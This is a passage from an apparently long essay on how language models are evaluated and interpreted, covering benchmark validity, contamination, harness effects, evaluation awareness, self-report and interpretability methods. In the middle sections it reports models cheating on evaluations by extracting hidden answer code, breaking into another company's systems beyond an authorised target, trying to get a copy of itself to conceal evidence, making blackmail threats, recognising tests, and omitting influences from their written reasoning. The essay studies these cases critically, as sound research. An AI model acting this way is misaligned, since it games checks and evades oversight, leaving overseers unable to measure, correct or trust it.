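- Function: do apologies make the chatbot more popular, so that companies release more like it?
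- Evolution: what did the chatbot inherit from earlier models and their developers' decisions?

Rahwan and Cebrian put the case more strongly in their Nautilus article *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*. They propose studying machines "without necessarily appealing to the machine's internal mechanisms", partly because neural networks are hard to interpret and companies keep them secret. They also say Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that nobody can guarantee certain properties of an algorithm without running it.

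This last argument is weaker than it sounds. Turing showed that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and running a program on one input doesn't show what it will do on another. The obstacle for language models is practical, since nobody can run a model on all 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens.

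*In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) treats behavioural and internal research as complementary, like cognitive psychology and neuroscience. Behavioural experiments can map what a model can do, and internal methods can then look for the mechanisms. Trott's main worry is sloppy behavioural evidence. Around that time, people were sharing screenshots of ChatGPT, including one in which it praised eating crushed glass, as proof of what it could or couldn't do, though a screenshot only shows that the model gave a particular response once. Trott asks researchers to say exactly which ability they mean, why their test measures it well, and how far their conclusions extend.

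### From a score to an ability

Noam Chomsky distinguished competence from performance in the 1960s, partly so that linguists could ignore slips of the tongue. People who lose track of a long sentence still know their grammar. Sceptics about language models usually apply the distinction the other way round, arguing that a model can perform well without having the ability. Millière and Buckner point out that it can be a mistake to infer an ability from success or a lack of ability from failure. They add that anyone who blames a failure on something other than a lack of ability needs independent evidence, since otherwise they could excuse any failure.

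Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, illustrate the problem. In a typical test, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam reads the label without looking inside, and the task is to work out what she thinks is in the bag. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did about as well on such tests as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes, such as making the bag transparent, and the model's answer was often still that Sam expected chocolate.

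Ullman found this out without looking inside the model. Someone who trusts behavioural evidence can therefore say that researchers should replace bad tests with better ones. Millière and Buckner doubt that better tests are enough. Psychologists can draw conclusions from the popcorn test because they have reasonable assumptions about how children solve it, and those assumptions may not hold for a language model.

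The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme version of this worry in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length, so it could pass any test of that length just by looking up the answers. Behaviour alone can't rule out such a machine in principle, but we can rule it out for the largest Llama 2 because its weights take up about 10^12 bits, far too few to store a separate answer to each of 10^94 inputs. If a model does well on a large and varied set of new questions, it must be using some more general procedure, though its answers don't show which procedure or where it stops working.

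### Do the tests measure what they claim to?

In psychology, a test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

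Many benchmarks relied on questions that happened to be available. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it wouldn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model gets 80% of 200 questions right and another gets 84%. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

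√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 200) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

A gap of 4 points is about what chance alone would often produce, yet a leaderboard would rank one model above the other.

The review's percentages are rough too. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark may still be good even if its paper doesn't argue for its validity.

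Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for more direct evidence by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. After dropping eight benchmarks with technical problems, the researchers found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of each kind agreed among themselves. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as "bias", often agreed weakly or not at all.

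Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how well two benchmarks would agree. Sharing a format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement more strongly (a coefficient of 0.275) than claiming to measure the same thing (0.138).

Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John could be biased or just reasoning badly. BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

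These results don't prove that reasoning benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make some models better at almost everything. People's scores on different mental tests also tend to correlate, and few psychologists conclude that vocabulary and arithmetic are the same skill. Some benchmark scores were also related as they should be. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on tests that penalise refusing harmless ones.

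### Leaked answers and broken tests

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Bean and colleagues note that it can happen even when developers act in good faith, because people copy and discuss popular benchmarks online. Simple checks for matching text miss paraphrases. Even without contamination, developers who keep choosing whatever raises their score may end up with methods that suit the benchmark better than the ability it is meant to measure.

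SWE-bench Verified became the best-known case. OpenAI published it in 2024 as a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model receives a problem's description and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It succeeds only if its code passes tests it can't see.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve. Engineers found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution could still fail.

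The 59.4% applies only to problems the company chose because o3 struggled with them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, though the other 362 may also have faults.

The second fault was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 try to elicit memorized material from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced specific details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini produced the description of a problem and the exact fix from little more than the problem's identification number.

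Broken tests lower scores by rejecting good work, while leaked answers raise them and can help a model pass even a broken test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it mentioned a setting added in a later version of the software. The tests required that setting, but the problem description didn't include it. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and nobody can tell from those figures how much of the rise came from better programming. The memory tests show that models remember some answers, but not how many points this adds.

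OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, so its verdict deserves some caution. But the research organisation Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If all those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%, but some had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass.

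### One model, several scores

Even on a sound set of questions, a model's score can change enormously depending on the harness it runs in. The harness is the program that passes the model the questions, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. A model's score depends on how efficiently it completes them compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

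Those two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort, which affects how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize published both harnesses' results at each setting, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly mattered. With the Standard harness it mattered a lot, and low effort did worse than none.

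OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a plausible explanation based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history got too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

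OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do, while ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that treats every company's models alike. Both positions are reasonable. The adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do with suitable support, and the standard score is better for comparing it with rivals. It is a mistake to compare one model's adapter score with another's standard score. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web acknowledges that its own coverage had done this by setting Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

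The scoring rule can matter just as much. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Length means how long a skilled person would take. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, METR fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = σ(b · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, and b measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.6, a model with a four-hour horizon completes about 77% of one-hour tasks.

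METR (2026) couldn't settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

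Part of the trouble is that METR has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer, so a few results can change the estimate a lot. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a person who weighs 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 pounds in boots.

None of the scoring rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the task's rules, but it can underrate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success makes some sense if the worry is what a model could achieve by any means, but breaking into a test takes a different skill from doing weeks of work. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

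### How much zero failures can show

The bound on the failure rate in the nerve-agent example comes from a short calculation. If a model fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering this bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

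In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and OpenAI included a claim based on this result in the model's launch.

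Very few trials are enough to show that Astra improved on 48%, but showing that it is safe takes very many. If a model's true rate were 48%, the chance of 20 clean trials in a row would be about 1 in 480,000. But 20 clean trials would still be consistent with a rate of up to 14%.

The bound is also too low if the trials resemble each other. Suppose 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios with 20 attempts each. If every attempt at a scenario turns out the same way, there are only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 5.8%. The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Even a huge number of trials with impossible programming tasks would be weak evidence of how a model handles someone's bank account.

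### When the subject can tell it is a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars didn't need to be conscious to do this. A language model might also behave differently when something in the prompt looks like a test, even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

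Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked how likely each one was to be a test. If you picked one test and one example of real use at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and a group of people scored 92%. The models had been asked to look for tests, so the results don't show how often they do so unprompted.

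System cards, the reports developers publish about a model's testing, give some evidence on whether models recognise when they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's automated assessments in 2025. The outside testing organisation Apollo Research saw so many such comments from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that it thought further work would be needed before its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment. METR also noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

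The number of times a model comments that it is being tested is an imperfect measure of how often it recognises tests, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it. If a new model comments less often, it may be worse at recognising tests, or just less likely to mention the ones it recognises.

Recognising that the blackmail test is a test seems to change a model's behaviour, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made threats after researchers suppressed its patterns for words such as "fake".

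A model's ability to recognise tests can undermine the statistics of zero failures. Suppose a model shows no failures in 1,000 trials, but it recognises 900 of them as tests and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Only the other 100 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in those situations rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises all 1,000, the trials provide no bound on that rate.

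METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and one that hides its misbehaviour well could produce the same test results. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

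### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a model to explain itself. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it carried the one, but its circuits don't do this. Carrying the one is how people explain addition in the text that models learn from.

People make similar mistakes. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position of the stockings.

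Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is better evidence of how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterwards. The answer can depend on this text, because the model draws on it while producing later tokens. The text can still omit things that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the models appeared to have used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

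Written reasoning is therefore much better for finding problems than for ruling them out. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the setting it shouldn't have had information about, which gave investigators a lead they could check against the software's history. METR wants developers to avoid training models on the content of this reasoning, because penalizing a model for writing down bad intentions might teach it to leave them out.

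Claims about a model's inner states are harder to check from the outside. Mint describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "introspect deeply" while counting to five. It wrote only the five numbers, so its output did not show whether it had acted on the instruction to introspect.

Checking a model's claims about its internal states requires knowing the right answer in advance. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added the pattern for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Its reports therefore sometimes depend on its internal states, but not often enough to be trusted without checking.

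### Subjects that change when people describe them

The philosopher Ian Hacking divided the things scientists classify into indifferent kinds and interactive kinds. Quarks are an indifferent kind, because calling something a quark makes no difference to it. Groups of people can be interactive kinds, because people can learn how others classify them and change in response, which may make the classification less accurate. For example, if doctors describe the typical behaviour of people with a disorder, some patients may come to fit the description better while others resist it, and doctors may then have to revise it.

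Language models are an interactive kind only in an unusual way, because describing a model can change models, but usually the next one rather than the one studied. Publishing a paper about a finished model doesn't alter its weights, but the model's successors may train on the paper, along with news stories about chatbots that blackmail people and discussions of how to spot a test. Developers also read the results and train the next model to do better.

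Contamination can teach a later model what a test looks like as well as its answers. A model that has learned to recognise tests for deception might give the approved response to them without becoming any more honest elsewhere.

### Better tests, and a look inside

The most obvious reply is to make tests more realistic. Researchers can build them from real tasks and remove signs of a test, such as implausible names or evidence that is too convenient. They can then check whether models can distinguish the tests from real use. If models do no better than chance, their behaviour in the tests is more likely to match their behaviour in real use. But the most important tests concern dangerous situations, and a convincing test of whether an agent would attack a real company might have to give it the means to do so.

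Researchers can also run the same task several times, changing only the hints that it is a test. If a model behaves worse without the hints, ordinary tests overstate how well it behaves. Monitoring models in actual use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, but developers may discover a failure only after it has done some harm.

Internal measurements can help where behaviour is ambiguous. Researchers can look for activations that indicate the model is being tested and see whether suppressing them changes its behaviour, as they did in the blackmail scenario. The results aren't conclusive, since the suppressed activations may also have other functions.

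Someone who thinks behaviour is the best evidence can accept all this. Researchers trust an internal measurement largely because it predicts or changes what a model does, so behaviour is still the final check. But anyone who replies this way concedes that watching a model's outputs may not be enough, and most outsiders can't do anything else. METR says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has merely got better at evading its developer's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

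## Whether an explanation of a model can be shown to be the right one

Looking inside a model is only useful if researchers can tell a right explanation from a wrong one. Several explanations may fit the same evidence equally well, and researchers then need an experiment for which they imply different results. A method may also produce a convincing explanation of a network that contains nothing to explain. Researchers can check for this by running the same method on a case where it should find nothing.

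### Two recipes for the same answer

Exclusive-or is a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Here are two ways to compute it:

Either but not both: (a or b) and not (a and b)

One without the other: (a and not b) or (b and not a)

Suppose a small network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, a and b, using two internal parts, P and Q, each of which is on (1) or off (0). The network could compute it as "either but not both", where P is "a or b" and Q is "a and b", or as "one without the other", where P is "a and not b" and Q is "b and not a".

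| Inputs a, b | P, Q in "either but not both" | P, Q in "one without the other" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both recipes always give the same outputs, so no behavioural test can show which one the network uses, but an intervention can. We can switch Q off while the inputs are 1, 1. If the network uses "either but not both", the output changes from 0 to 1, because only Q was keeping it at 0. If it uses "one without the other", the output stays at 0, because Q was already off.

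Switching Q on is a worse test, even though the recipes would also give different results. With the inputs 0, 0, it would put an "either but not both" network in a state where "a and b" is true but "a or b" is false. No input produces that state, so the network's behavior there may be poor evidence of how it normally works.

Even the good test depends on assumptions about the parts. The experimenter has to know where P and Q are, be able to change one without changing the other, and know which activations count as on. Real neurons take a range of values. If a neuron holds a + b, its value is 0, 1 or 2, so it appears to compute "a or b" if the threshold for on is 0.5, and "a and b" if the threshold is 1.5. A neuron that holds a − b can similarly be read as "a without b" or "b without a". A layer with both neurons contains the parts of both recipes, and an experimenter can choose between them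 only by finding out what the later layers use.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and modeling assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the stated criteria allow only that explanation.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many explanations the field's usual criteria allow, using networks small enough to list the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or perfectly.

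They first went through the possible circuits in the network and kept the 85 that still gave the right answers after they deleted everything else. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron so that the operations always matched the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behaved like its parts under intervention. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms they had listed for networks of this depth, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

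Most of these explanations are incompatible. Méloux and colleagues call explanations incompatible when they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. None of their networks had exactly one explanation, and the median number they found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 when they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

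These numbers may overstate the problem for language models. Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so an explanation doesn't have to get much right. An explanation of how a model names capital cities would have to fit thousands of prompts. Consistent with this, the researchers found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logical operations at once, although the decline stopped at about four. Many of the 85 circuits also probably overlap heavily.

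But a language model has far more parts to build rival explanations from, and nobody knows which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should have to show why.

Deleting everything outside a circuit is a weak test of whether the circuit explains a network's behavior, because networks often have backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. A network copies its input X to two parts, A and B, and its output is on if either part is on. The network still works if you delete either part alone, so "only A matters" and "only B matters" both pass the test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size and interchangeable.

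A better test is to turn A on while X is off. The network's output turns on, but "only B matters" predicts it will stay off. The same test on B rules out "only A matters", which leaves the correct explanation that both parts contribute. This was easy because the network was built for the paper, so the location of the backup was already known. In a large model, a backup may work only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an unsolved problem.

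### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. It requires a network, a simpler algorithm, and a mapping τ that translates the network's states into the algorithm's states. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm:

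τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here ω(i) is the change to the algorithm that corresponds to i. This condition resembles the one for a summary to have a law of its own, but it also has to hold under interventions. For the Dallas question, the algorithm might be to find the city's state and then look up that state's capital. Changing the state to California makes the algorithm give "Sacramento", so the corresponding change to the network should make it give "Sacramento" too.

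Researchers usually test whether a model implements a proposed algorithm by intervening on the part of the model thought to represent one of the algorithm's variables. They replace that part's value with its value from a run on another input, then check whether the model's output matches what the algorithm gives after the corresponding swap. The share of matches is called interchange-intervention accuracy.

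A step in the algorithm may not correspond to particular neurons. Researchers therefore put the layer's vector h through an invertible function φ, swap some entries of the result, and then undo φ:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen entries taken from φ(h_other))

This swaps neurons if φ leaves the vector unchanged, or directions in activation space if φ is a rotation, as it is in many studies. A training program adjusts φ so that as many swaps as possible succeed.

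In 2025 Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this definition is almost empty if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm that performs a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as pieces of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.
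- For every layer and every output, some activations in that layer produce that output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues think these are reasonable for networks that people use, though they note that the second and third can fail.

Roughly, the proof works because a vector that identifies the input is enough to calculate anything about it. φ can therefore calculate what the algorithm would output after a swap and set activations that make the network produce that output, so the swap succeeds because of φ's calculation.

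They also showed that a program can find such mappings in practice. They used sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which a model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two people is doing the giving and answers with the other. When φ was a multi-layer neural network, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the network performs the task correctly.

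Two of their results are more encouraging. When φ could only rotate the vector, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model learned the task. A flexible φ had low accuracy on names it hadn't been trained on, whereas a mapping that had captured how the model tracks givers and receivers should have worked for those names too. Testing on new names therefore seems a good way to catch a φ that has only memorised its examples, though passing wouldn't prove that the mapping was right.

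### Different dictionaries from the same model

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, raise a similar problem. Their training starts from random weights, and many dictionaries may do about equally well. If the features are the model's own, different starting points should lead to much the same dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked this by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm to pair the features of two dictionaries to maximize their overall similarity. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that adds it to the output. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner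 when matched by either vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine dictionaries trained for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others.

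Some unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the second autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might never learn that the first feature existed.

Agreement fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for older designs that penalise active features than for the newer design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found agreement above 90% with smaller dictionaries of the older kind. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

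A later study suggests the disagreement is less serious than it looks. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features were near one extreme or the other, with many appearing in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. This higher average doesn't contradict the figures of 42% and 30%, because the study used a different model, smaller dictionaries and a looser rule for matching.

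Removing unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, and much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they were active. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things such as capital letters and word fragments.

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Two surveyors could similarly describe the same flat field using different axes, one north and east, the other northeast and southeast. In cases like this, it may be wrong to ask which individual features are real, because the evidence identifies only the region they cover together.

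Agreement between runs shows that a feature doesn't depend on the random start, but every run uses the same method and could share its biases. Researchers still have to intervene on a stable feature to show that the model uses it.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found task-related activity in the salmon's brain.

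The apparent activity resulted from the number of tests. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. If there are 10,000 cubes and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will seem active even if nothing is happening. Once the researchers corrected for this, the activity disappeared. According to *Go Figure* (2025), a paper about brain images, many readers misunderstood the study because its only figure showed the results before the correction. The study's point was that researchers should correct for multiple tests, not that brain scans are worthless.

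*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability research needs a similar reckoning. It uses "dead salmon" for a case in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and still get an explanation. A system of this kind is called a null model. The simplest null model for a trained network is one with the same architecture and random weights. Researchers can apply their method to many such networks and calculate:

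p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. One set of probes used activations from BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, which researchers might have taken as evidence that BERT represents sentiment. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on activations from random versions of BERT.

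The result means that the probe's accuracy isn't evidence that BERT itself computed the sentiment. A random network still passes on a lot of information about its input, and a probe can learn that words like "awful" appear in bad reviews. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The paper reports that its lead over the random networks was larger in later layers, though the difference wasn't significant.

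A trained model passed another test, in which the paper used the activations of Pythia 160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The vectors for the names explained about 45% of the variation in location before the first block, but only about 38% after passing through blocks with random weights. The trained blocks improved slightly on the initial vectors, and by the last layers they were clearly ahead of the random ones. The model had therefore learned some geography beyond what was in the initial vectors, though far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

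The choice of null model depends on what researchers want to know. To find out what the blocks add, they should randomise the blocks and keep the initial vectors, as in the geography test. Randomising everything tests whether training contributed anything. These comparisons often take little compute, because some require only a single run of the altered network.

### Interpreting a random transformer

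Researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by whether another language model can describe their features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this measure would give random models low scores. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

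- the ordinary trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors that represent each token at the start and end
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which had the trained weights but received a new random vector every time a token appeared

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, after reading passages in which each feature was active. It then used each description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in more passages. The score measures how well it separated correct markings from incorrect ones, where 0.5 is expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

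In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. Measures of how well the autoencoder copied the activations were also often similar for the two versions. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models.

The control suggests why the random models did so well. In all the other versions, a given token always starts with the same vector, and random weights don't destroy this regularity. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that responds only to "Tuesday". The description "the word Tuesday" is accurate, but the feature can exist without the model having learned anything.

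Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how many different tokens each feature responded to. A feature active only on "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise like this. So the features of trained and random models differed in ways that the standard scores didn't reflect.

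They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, and they recommend comparing every result with results from random models. They say that some features from trained models clearly come from learned computation. They also suggest that the autoencoders may be describing the random models correctly, since even a random network transforms its input.

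The experiment doesn't directly challenge evidence from interventions. Researchers can't make a random model talk as if it were the Golden Gate Bridge, because it doesn't talk sensibly about anything. Similarly, an arbitrary change to the activations might disrupt the Dallas answer, but it would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". Such specific results are hard to explain as accidents. But interventions can have the same problem, since Sutter and colleagues got perfect results on random models by making φ flexible enough.

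### Choosing between rivals

One reply is that having several explanations isn't a problem, because explanations at different levels can all be true. Williams and colleagues apply this to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. A feature for "dogs" might become separate features for "puppies" and "sheepdogs". The two dictionaries seem to contradict each other only if we assume that there is a single correct list of features.

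This is a good answer to feature splitting, but it doesn't reconcile the two recipes for exclusive-or, which describe the same parts at the same level and disagree about what happens when someone switches Q off. At most one of them can be right about a network with those parts. Méloux and colleagues fixed the purpose and the way of simplifying so that nobody could explain their results as a difference in levels.

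Two explanations may predict the same result for every possible experiment. Méloux and colleagues mention Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If explanations of a model differed only in this way, it would hardly matter which one an engineer used. But rival explanations usually make the same predictions only for the experiments people have tried. They can differ on how the model will respond to a new prompt, and someone may have needed the explanation to predict that response.

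Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right that each network has one ideal explanation, the available evidence may not be enough to identify it.

Another reply is to restrict the mapping φ to rotations of the vector, in which case Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply. There is some reason to accept this restriction, because attention and feed-forward layers begin by multiplying vectors by weights and so can easily use information that lies along a direction. If only an elaborate network can extract a piece of information, it is less clear that the next layer can use it. The restriction also fits the finding that accuracy with rotations rose as the model learned its task.

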